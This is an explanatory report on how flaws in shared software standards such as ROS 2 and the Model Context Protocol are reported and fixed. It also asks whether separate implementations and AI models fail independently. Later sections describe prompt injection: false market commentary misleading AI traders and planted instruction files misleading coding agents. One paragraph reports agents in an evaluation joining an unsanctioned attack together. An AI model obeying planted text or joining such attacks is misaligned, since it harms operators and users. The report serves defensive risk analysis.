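REP-2006 covers only a defined set of common ROS 2 packages. It does not cover flaws in a manufacturer's own software, although the project's security group offers to help people who find them reach the right company. REP-2006 acknowledges that more companies were selling ROS-based products and that some would have flaws before they had a process for receiving reports. It describes what someone who reports a flaw can expect in much more detail than how an operator will learn that a fix exists.

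Few people were available to do this work. According to 2020 meeting notes from the ROS 2 Security Working Group, one member was reviewing changes to SROS2 and another was fixing its bugs. By September, the security tests had been failing for months. The group also planned to write guidance to help robot makers set up their own reporting policies, but it put this on hold "pending vendor needs", and the task was still open in November. Passing warnings and fixes from the shared project to manufacturers was therefore the least developed part of the system.

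### The 83 disputed vulnerabilities

A small security team can also lose time to reports that describe no real flaw. In April 2024, Mark Esler of Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, wrote to a public security mailing list about 83 recent CVEs for ROS and ROS 2. They credited two researchers, Yash Patel and Parag Rughani, and MITRE, the organisation that runs the CVE catalogue, had issued the numbers. Esler (2024), in *83 bogus CVEs assigned to Robot Operating System (ROS)*, gave several reasons to think the entries were empty:

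- The descriptions were vague, and neither they nor the researchers' 2022 paper contained evidence of a flaw.
- Three entries cited that paper, but its more technical part came from a beginners' tutorial for ROS 2, which it did not credit.
- One entry described a "critical" flaw in ROS Kinetic Kame when used with Python 3, which that release doesn't support.
- Some entries said the ROS 2 developers were preparing a security update. The developers said nobody had contacted them, and they thought the flaws were probably not real.

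Patel (2024) replied about two hours later. He said that the findings came from laboratory attacks on real robots, some running old ROS versions that industry still uses, and that the descriptions lacked detail because the full papers were not yet out. He was preparing a separate document with the evidence, and he offered to request the withdrawal of the CVEs if people still doubted them.

Patel had a point about old versions, since a robot can stay in service long after developers stop supporting its software. But if a description doesn't say where a flaw is, maintainers can't fix it and operators can't check whether it affects them. If the researchers had to save the evidence for a paper, they could have sent it privately to the ROS 2 developers, who had an address for such reports.

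MITRE first marked the entries as disputed. NVD, the US vulnerability database, received the entry on the ROS 2 release Iron Irwini on 9 April 2024 and marked it as rejected on 26 May, after an investigation found no reasonable evidence of a vulnerability. For nearly seven weeks, an operator who checked installed software against the catalogue could have received a warning about remote attacks with no update to install.

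The 83 entries also distorted the public record. They outnumbered the CVEs from the 2021 DDS study by more than six to one, so anyone who judged ROS by its CVE count would have concluded that its security had suddenly become much worse. Disproving all 83 would also take a developer more than eight working weeks, at half a day each. Users of a shared project all rely on the same few maintainers, so a false report that takes up the maintainers' time affects every user.

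### Floods of reports in 2025 and 2026

AI tools have since made such reports much easier to write. In July 2026, a moderator of the mailing list where Esler had posted, which Openwall (2026) hosts, complained about a series of messages that were almost certainly AI-generated. Some asked for CVE numbers on the list, and the senders seemed unsure whether they were making the flaws public or keeping them secret, although posting to the list had already made the flaws public.

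The best-known case is curl, a data-transfer tool built into a huge range of other software. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reports that curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, considered fewer than 5% of the bug reports he received in 2025 legitimate. He ended the project's cash rewards for finding bugs, stopped accepting reports for a month, and then resumed without the rewards.

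Agent software has had the same problem. The maintainers of OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent, said in GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral meet the maintainers building and securing it* that some contributors ran automated systems that searched its code for issues and submitted hundreds of proposed changes. *Agent Security Slop*, a page of personal notes, counts 1,142 security reports to the project in five months, of which the maintainers closed 60% as non-issues. These figures may be unreliable, because the notes also give a rate of 16.6 reports a day, while 1,142 in five months is between seven and eight a day. The scale is plausible, though, because 360's *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Risk Analysis* found that the project had published more than 535 security advisories by 11 May 2026.

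Unlike the ROS entries, many of the OpenClaw reports described real flaws. If 60% of them were worthless, more than 450 were either valid or still open. The maintainers could neither ignore the reports nor read them quickly.

Requiring a reproducer, a small test that makes the bug appear, can help filter reports, but AI can write those too. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) found that maintainers rejected about 24% of AI-generated reproducers, compared with 5% of others. It also quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, who saw the AI submissions to his project improve from junk to "real reports".

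Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained that its security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because many people were finding the same bugs with the same tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. If several honest researchers find a flaw in the same month, an attacker with the same tools may find it too. REP-2006's 90 days of secrecy give maintainers time to fix a flaw only as long as nobody else finds it, which is becoming harder to count on.

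### Who receives reports about agent software

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project handles vulnerability reports in a similar way to ROS 2. It accepts private reports through GitHub, on the page of the affected SDK or, for a flaw in the standard, on the specification's page. When the maintainers of one SDK receive a report, they also consider whether the problem extends to the others. This matters because OX Security found the same risky behaviour in every official SDK. Finders who can't reach the right maintainer can contact the project's security group.

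Model Context Protocol's process for reporting vulnerabilities has two gaps. First, the project lists behaviours it considers intentional and does not treat reports about them as vulnerabilities. Maintainers need some such list to avoid answering the same complaint repeatedly, but a finder who disagrees about what should be intentional, as OX did with Anthropic, can follow the correct procedure and still get no fix. Second, the project's *Security Policy* describes its reference servers, which are sample programs, as educational examples and excludes them from vulnerability reporting. Developers may still copy code from them, including any flaws.

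Each agent framework handles security reports and bulletins in its own way. IBM publishes the bulletins for Langflow, while reports about OpenClaw go through GitHub. A flaw that affects several frameworks therefore needs several reports. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel et al., 2026) found that six agent frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and Microsoft's AutoGen, would run a tool call without checking whether the text that prompted it came from an attacker. The paper mentions a report to LangGraph's maintainers but none to the other five projects. The DDS researchers, by contrast, had worked with CISA, which wrote to every vendor.

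### How many MCP servers get repaired

Thousands of MCP servers sit below the SDKs and frameworks, and many have a single author. Ananto and colleagues tested 273 open-source servers for tools that do something their own descriptions rule out. For example, a tool described as reading files in one project folder may also open files elsewhere on the machine. This doesn't crash the tool, so ordinary testing tends to miss it. The researchers' program read each tool's description, worked out which inputs the tool should reject, and sent it some to see whether it did.

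The program flagged 508 possible bugs. The researchers checked them by hand, threw out 103 that weren't vulnerabilities and merged 152 duplicates. That left 253 bugs in 118 servers, or 43% of the servers tested.

| Kind of bug | Number |
|---|---|
| Returning dangerous input unchanged in the reply | 115 |
| Reading or writing files outside the permitted folder | 64 |
| Letting input forge entries in a log | 58 |
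| Contacting private network addresses | 7 |
| Sending sensitive files out | 5 |
| Running an outsider's commands | 3 |
| Leaving a temporary file behind | 1 |

The total makes the bugs look more serious than they are, because more than two thirds concern replies, logs or leftover files and often do little harm. The other 79 could expose files, internal networks or the machine itself. The sample left out servers that needed an account or wouldn't start, so the 43% may not apply to MCP servers in general.

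Ananto and colleagues do not say how many of the 118 servers' developers they contacted, or how many of the bugs have been fixed. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) has the best evidence on repairs. It followed 53 publicly reported flaws in 45 MCP servers. Developers had fixed 37 of the flaws (about 70%), had tried to fix another four in ways that an attacker could still get round, and had not tried to fix the other 12.

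The repaired flaws took an average of 37 days to fix after they became public. The unrepaired ones had been public for an average of 92 days when the researchers stopped counting, so the eventual figure must be higher. Developers weren't necessarily careless, since the average fix changed about 204 lines of code in three files, which is a lot of work for a volunteer. Many of the flaws came from popular servers or the national catalogue, so obscure servers may do worse.

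In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026), an independent researcher, describes sending 68 advisories about such flaws to the developers of MCP servers over about ten weeks. When the paper appeared, 19 of the advisories were public and the rest were still under a 90-day embargo. Some developers replied and patched within a day, while others didn't reply for weeks. Some had abandoned the code, although copies of it were still running on the internet. Many listed no security contact, and *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) reports the same problem.

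It is hard to tell whether a server has been repaired. Padilla scanned for public MCP servers four times in July 2026. The third scan found 464 servers, and 193 of them had disappeared by the fourth, three days later. Nine of the missing servers had critical flaws. Their owners may have fixed and moved them, or just switched them off, and the same code could return at a new address.

The common-standard view holds up better for official SDKs than for servers written by individuals. An official SDK has a known place to report flaws, maintainers who share information with each other, and a large audience for fixes. One person's server may have none of these, even though it uses the same protocol and an agent may trust it just as much.

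### A year's notice before MCP removes a feature

Sometimes the fix is to remove a risky feature from the standard. MCP used to have no formal process for this, so a removal could break existing products without warning. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026), a guide to the release candidate for the July version, describes the new policy. Features that the maintainers mark as deprecated must keep working for at least 12 months, and a public register shows when each one may be removed.

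The first group can be removed on 28 July 2027 at the earliest. It includes dynamic client registration, an older way of carrying messages over the web, and sampling, which lets a server request text from the agent's own model. Jaiswal writes that sampling made it harder to reason about who trusts whom.

A year gives developers a fair chance to change their software, and companies that know the date are more likely to plan for it than to refuse the new version. But a feature with a known security drawback stays in the standard for at least that long. Most operators can stop using sampling now. The policy applies only to the standard. It doesn't specify how long an SDK's maintainers will keep fixing older releases, which matters to anyone who has pinned one.

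### Pinning, and when to let go of it

Pinning an older version protected many LiteLLM users from the compromised release of March 2026, but it would also have blocked any fix released that day. How often an operator should update depends on whether compromised releases or missed fixes pose the greater risk.

The March release was available for 152 minutes. Suppose operators fetch the newest version at regular intervals, at times unrelated to the attack. The chance of a fetch falling within those 152 minutes is:

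152 minutes ÷ minutes between fetches, up to a maximum of 100%

A genuine repair, on the other hand, waits on average for half of the interval.

| How often the operator fetches a new version | Chance of receiving the March malware | Average wait for a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 100% | 30 minutes |
| Every day | 11% | 12 hours |
| Every week | 1.5% | 3.5 days |
| Every 90 days | 0.1% | 45 days |
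| Every day, but only versions at least seven days old | 0% | 7.5 days |

In this comparison, a waiting period avoids the malware completely and delivers repairs six times as fast as updating every 90 days. It would also have avoided the October release, which was available for less than two hours. If an MCP server's flaw takes 37 days to fix, a 7.5-day wait lengthens total exposure by about a fifth, while a 45-day wait more than doubles it.

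But the week after a fix is released may be the worst time to be without it, because an attacker can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Operators could make an exception for urgent security fixes, but somebody would have to check them, since an attacker could describe a malicious release as an urgent fix. Waiting also works only if someone finds the malware in the meantime. Researchers noticed the March release because it crashed a machine that had installed it. If everybody waited seven days, discovery would depend on people who scan new packages without using them, and malware that stayed inactive for a month would still get through.

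Signed releases let an operator confirm that a version came from the maintainer's own release system, without delaying repairs. Signing could have exposed the March upload if users' tools had checked signatures, but not the October upload, which LiteLLM's own system signed.

A component inventory lists every library in a product, including those that other libraries bring in. When a warning about LiteLLM arrives, a company can search its inventory and discover that it has a copy through CrewAI. The inventory doesn't block bad releases or install fixes. It usually misses copied code under another name, and it gives little information about a hosted service whose supplier keeps its own list private.

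It probably makes sense for most operators to pin versions, keep an inventory, and make someone responsible for updating the pinned versions after a short delay. Only the last of these costs money every month, and it is the easiest to drop. One update isn't always enough. Langflow's July fix, for example, proved incomplete.

### What EU law now requires

*Get Ready*, by the lawyers Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026), points out that until recently companies mostly decided for themselves whether to tell anyone about a flaw. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has changed this for manufacturers of hardware and software that connect to a network. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirmed that the Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, as planned. The online reporting system is running, and the Act's rules on product design follow in December 2027.

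A manufacturer has to report, within short deadlines, any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting and any severe incident that affects a product's security.

| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware |
| Detailed notification | 72 hours after it becomes aware |
| Final report on an exploited vulnerability | 14 days after a patch or workaround is available |
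| Final report on a severe incident | One month after the detailed notification |

The reporting duty also covers flaws in other people's components and products already on sale, even those exempt from the later design rules. If attackers exploit a flaw in a DDS library inside a robot, the robot's manufacturer must report it after confirming that the robot is affected. The same applies to a company that sells an agent application containing an MCP SDK. A manufacturer without an inventory of components may take days to confirm that its product is affected, delaying the report.

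The duties would not have applied to most of the flaws in this section. Nobody knew of attacks on the DDS products in 2021, and Ananto and colleagues found their 253 bugs in tests. The duties fit the poisoned LiteLLM releases better, because a product that contained one would probably have had a severe incident. The reports go to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to national response teams, which can warn others. But a manufacturer still has to produce a fix, and operators have to install it.

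The Act has a separate category for stewards, organisations that support open-source software without selling it as a product. The foundation that houses MCP and the body that maintains ROS could both be stewards. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* states that manufacturers must report now and that stewards will do so "once applicable", so stewards' reporting duties have not yet started. A person who publishes an MCP server as a hobby is usually neither a manufacturer nor a steward. Many of the developers Padilla tried to reach were hobbyists like this, and the law gives them no new reason to answer.

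## Do different implementations or models fail independently?

When a repair comes late or never, an operator can still limit how many agents one flaw reaches by running more than one implementation. Take 1,000 agents on the same SDK, and suppose there is a 2% chance each year that an attacker compromises all of them through it. The expected loss is 20 agents a year. The operator then moves 500 agents to a separately written SDK with the same 2% risk. The expected loss is still 20, but if the two SDKs fail independently, the chances of a large loss change:

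chance of losing all 1,000: 2% × 2% = 0.04%, down from 2%

chance of losing at least 500: 1 − 0.98² = 3.96%, up from 2%

The split helps if 500 working agents can keep the business open, but it nearly doubles the chance of a leak if every agent can read the same customer list.

The benefit also depends on whether the two SDKs fail independently. Let *c* be the chance that the second SDK fails in a year when the first one does. The chance of losing everything is 2% × *c*, and the chance of losing at least half is 2% × (2 − *c*).

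| c | Chance of losing all 1,000 | Chance of losing at least 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent) | 0.04% | 3.96% |
| 25% | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 1% | 3% |
| 100% | 2% | 2% |

A specification flaw still affects all 1,000 agents. The split can help only with implementation flaws, and only if the second SDK's programmers don't make the same mistakes as the first's.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

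Engineers have long tried to make software safer through N-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program separately and a voting system uses the answer that most of the programs give. By the mid-1980s, Airbus was using a pair of separately written programs to control the slats and flaps on the A310's wings. Engineers expected the method to be very reliable, but their calculations depended on the programs failing independently.

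In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave the same specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss it with one another. Each student wrote a program that read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. A program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a reference program.

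Six of the programs never failed, and all but four gave the right answers on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126 tests.

Some pairs were much more alike than this average suggests. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one California program failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed together. An attacker who found any input that broke the Virginia program could have used it against the California one too.

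Some students had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

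They interpreted this result cautiously. The programs were short, the longest about 1,000 lines, and all addressed one problem. The result meant that several versions might be less reliable than the theory predicted, but it did not show that they were useless.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students rejected the result. They argued that a stricter development process would have removed most of the faults before the programs entered the experiment. In their own six-program project, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

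About five years after the experiment, Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the thing to count was failures on the same input, not identical faults. Two programs with different mistakes can still fail on the same input, and only the failures affect the result of a vote. The UCLA team had not published the failure rates needed to test independence. Its 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

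Knight and Leveson quote the critics at length in their reply, but it is still one side's account. Its best support comes from a NASA-led project in which four universities produced 20 programs with a process close to the one the critics preferred. According to Knight and Leveson, the project's researchers, who included one of the critics, John Kelly, also found that the failures were not independent. The NASA study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, cautions in its summary that redundancy may not improve software as much as it improves hardware.

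Voting still helped in both experiments. In Knight and Leveson's, a single program failed on average about once in 1,400 tests, and a group of three failed about once in 25,000. If the programs had failed independently, the group's rate would have been closer to once in a million. The actual improvement could be enough for someone who needs only a moderate one, but anyone who assumed independence would greatly overestimate the group's reliability.

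Testing can't easily show whether different implementations or models fail independently in the most dangerous systems. US aviation rules allow critical aircraft systems about one failure per billion hours, which is more than 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level of reliability.

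### The same experiment with AI programmers

Hiring several teams to write the same SDK is expensive, but a coding agent can produce another version cheaply. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested whether such versions fail independently by repeating the 1986 experiment with AI programmers. Each of 23 models wrote the program from the original specification in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests.

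| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 27 students at two universities | 23 models in five coding tools |
| Programs in the main test | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Tests on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected with independent failures | About 126 | About 115 |

More than half of the AI-written programs passed all one million tests, but the others tended to fail together. In 87 of the 158 pairs of failing programs from different coding tools, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Changing the programming language often made no difference either.

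Most of the shared failures came from one test in the specification, which checks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. A few other failures came from an ambiguity in the specification about how to compare angles. A clearer specification might have prevented those, which suggests that a standard's maintainers can make separate implementations safer by removing ambiguities.

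Groups of three again did better than single programs, averaging 131 failures instead of 387. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the method is useful, and it is, at least for ordinary errors. But one small geometry problem may be a poor guide to how network software fails.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used a wider range of tasks. They had 12 models solve 224 programming problems in five languages. For each pair of programs, they compared the number of shared failures with the number expected by chance:

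expected shared failures = failures of one program × failures of the other ÷ number of tests

If one program fails 6 of 30 tests and another fails 5, for example, they would share one failure on average by chance. On ordinary inputs, an average of 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as the largest allowed value, the figure was 72%. Edge cases matter for security because attackers often look for inputs that programmers forgot.

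When five programs voted, average reliability rose from 88% to 91%, less than half the improvement that independent failures would have produced. When all five came from the same model, voting achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. Yet those groups were more reliable overall, at 94%, probably because the better models supplied more of the programs good enough to include. This supports Schneier's point that one well-made system can be safer than a varied collection of weaker ones.

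Several of the 12 models were already old by 2026. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes would not necessarily be independent. A company that has two coding agents each write an SDK should therefore test both SDKs on the same difficult inputs before treating one as a backup for the other.

### Changing the communication layer in ROS 2

ROS 2 lets robot builders replace their middleware without rewriting the robot's programs. Switching might help, since most of the programming errors found in DDS products in 2021 were each limited to a single product. But a robot that moves from Fast DDS to Cyclone DDS keeps the same protocol, including its weakness in handling discovery messages.

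Zenoh offers a larger change because it uses a different protocol. The ROS 2 team spent two months in 2023 looking for an alternative to DDS. Open Robotics' *ROS 2 Alternative middleware report* (2023) concluded that Zenoh, which was also the alternative users recommended most, best met the requirements. Zenoh became the first non-DDS middleware to reach ROS 2's highest support tier with the Kilted Kaiju release of May 2025 (Open Robotics, *ROS 2 Kilted Kaiju Released*).

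An operator who switches from DDS to Zenoh to escape a DDS flaw could leave the robot just as exposed. The switch looks easy, since the ROS 2 documentation's *Working with Zenoh* guide tells users to change one setting and start a Zenoh router, a program that helps the robot's other programs communicate. But the router needs protection too. Clearpath Robotics, a robot maker, warns its customers that the default router accepts connections from every network the robot is on and doesn't require authentication.

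Zenoh support in ROS 2 is also young. In the forum thread *Wire Breaking Change in rmw_zenoh for ROS 2 Jazzy*, a developer explains that the team prepared an update for an existing release that would have broken compatibility with earlier versions, but withdrew it before it reached users. Some features also reach Zenoh later. Open Robotics' *ROS 2 Lyrical Luth Released!* describes a faster way to handle large blocks of data that worked only with Fast DDS at the time of the May 2026 release.

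The main obstacle to mixing implementations is that robots that work together usually need the same middleware. Even two DDS products may not communicate reliably with each other, so the ROS 2 documentation's *Different ROS 2 middleware vendors* page recommends using the same middleware throughout a system. A warehouse could run 50 robots on Fast DDS and 50 on Zenoh if the two groups worked separately. If the groups had to coordinate, the warehouse would need a bridge between them, and a fault in the bridge could affect both.

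The alternatives also share some code. All of them connect to the same core ROS 2 libraries, and the DDS-based options share further packages, according to the ROS 2 documentation's *ROS 2 middleware implementations* page. Switching vendors would not remove a flaw in that shared code.

### What an agent fleet could vary

Agents have less freedom to change protocols, because an agent that stopped using MCP would lose access to tools that offer no other connection. An operator can more easily vary the SDK, because clients written in Python and TypeScript can use the same MCP server. Half a fleet could change SDKs without losing access to its tools. Mixing implementations should be easier with MCP than in ROS 2.

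The two halves may still share design flaws and dependencies. The official SDKs all start local servers in the risky way that OX Security criticised, and two different agent frameworks can both install LiteLLM. An operator would have to compare everything each half installs and the online services it uses. Otherwise, the company could pay for a second system that the same poisoned package would compromise.

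The closest equivalent to Zenoh would be a second way to reach a few essential tools. For example, a company's refund server could accept requests from staff software through an ordinary web interface as well as from agents through MCP. If a flaw forced the company to turn MCP off, employees could still issue refunds. The second route would need its own login and permissions, and attackers could target it too while it was open. The company could keep it closed until an emergency, but would have to test it regularly.

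None of these changes helps if the weakness is in a model that both halves of the fleet use.

### What a shared model could cost

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) use methods that banks apply to loans to estimate the effect of agents sharing a model. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System but write in their own names. A bank can absorb defaults that happen separately, but a recession makes many borrowers default at once. The paper treats a shared model as a similar influence on all the agents that use it.

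Its simulation calculates the risk capital a company would need per agent to cover recoverable losses in all but the worst 1% of cases.

| Fleet | Risk capital per agent | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | $2,245 | $2,245 |
| 256 independent agents | $153 | About $39,000 |
| 256 agents that share a base model | $782 | About $200,000 |

Pooling helps the independent agents because when some have bad results, others have ordinary ones. The average loss is $59 per agent, and the independent fleet needs to hold about 2.6 times that. In the fleet with a shared model, many agents have bad results together, so the company needs about five times as much.

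The simulation gives each agent a score:

score = √r × F + √(1 − r) × ε

*F* is a random number shared by the whole fleet, and *ε* is a random number specific to each agent. An attack takes hold when the score falls below a threshold, which happens in 3% of customer sessions. *r* sets how much *F* matters. When *r* is 0, the agents are independent, and when it is 1, an attack takes hold of all of them or none. The paper's main simulation uses 0.55. At that value, an attack that takes hold of one agent has about a 23% chance of also taking hold of any particular other agent, instead of 3%.

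An attack also raises the chance of a harmful financial action from 0.4% to 18% at each of the 12 steps in a session. At the same time, it cuts the share of the damage that the company can reverse from 85% to 25% and makes the agent's actions reach 2.5 times as far.

Nagaraj and Lee chose all these values as illustrations. The gap between $153 and $782 follows from their assumption that agents on one model have a strong common influence, so it isn't evidence for that assumption. The figures also leave out irreversible losses, which Nagaraj and Lee argue a company must prevent because no amount of capital can undo them. The comparison is between one shared model and complete independence, but a real company would be choosing between one model and two or three, which might resemble one another.

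### Do different models make the same errors?

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) compares seven models, which do seem to resemble one another. The researchers gave each model 64 descriptions of a financial market and asked how it would trade. If a share is worth $120 but costs $100, a sensible trader buys. They estimated how much of each model's trading the gap between value and price explained, then compared the unexplained part across models.

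If the models' remaining behaviour were independent, it would mostly cancel out in a large group. With an average correlation of ρ between models, the share of one model's variance that is left after averaging *N* models is:

ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ N

Averaging seven independent models would leave 1/7, or about 14%, of a single model's error variance. The measured correlation between models was nearly 0.5, so averaging seven of them leaves about 55%, and averaging an unlimited number would still leave almost half.

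Stronger models were more alike, and two models from the same company were not significantly more alike than two from different companies. If that holds elsewhere, buying a second model from another supplier may give less protection than it appears. But seven models make only 21 pairs, and one unusual model affects six of them. The remainder also isn't all error, because the models could have had the same good reason to respond to a price trend or an analyst's opinion.

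In a second experiment, closer to prompt injection, Ross and colleagues simulated markets in which every AI trader received the same false commentary, which claimed that the share's stated value was 25% to 30% too high. They tested three models from Anthropic and Google, one at a time. All three always traded in the right direction when the commentary was neutral, but only 42% to 68% of the time when it was false. With the false commentary, prices in all-AI markets strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as in a market of random traders. The same misleading text worked on models from both companies. Adding more AI traders improved prices when the shared information was accurate, so the traders' similar behaviour was harmful only when that information was wrong.

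Coding agents face a more direct version of this problem. Many read instruction files that tell them how to work on a software project. In an October 2026 test, planted instruction files misled one coding agent in over 90% of attempts. In a different variant of the test, they misled another agent in about half. The second agent may have resisted better or faced a weaker attack, so these rates can't show that it was safer.

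They also don't show how often one file would mislead both agents. Suppose two agents read the same files, and attacks succeeded exactly 90% of the time against the first and 50% against the second. At least 40% of the files would mislead both, since only 10% fail against the first agent, and at most 50% could. If the agents' errors were independent, the figure would be 45%. When attacks succeed this often, using two models gives little protection even if their errors are independent. If each rate were 2%, the overlap could be anywhere from zero to 2%, so independence would matter much more.

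In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, found that many agents in one evaluation had joined the same unsanctioned attack. The agents had been in contact with one another, so the behaviour may have spread between them.

An operator considering a second model as a reviewer could measure how often the same texts mislead both models. Suppose 100 of 1,000 harmless test texts mislead the main model and 50 mislead the reviewer. If the models failed independently, the formula that Nogueira and colleagues use would predict 100 × 50 ÷ 1,000 = 5 texts that mislead both. If the operator finds about five, the reviewer could catch about 95 of the main model's 100 errors. If the operator finds 40, the reviewer would miss 40 of those errors, and the money might be better spent on a limit that doesn't depend on any model, such as a daily cap on refunds.
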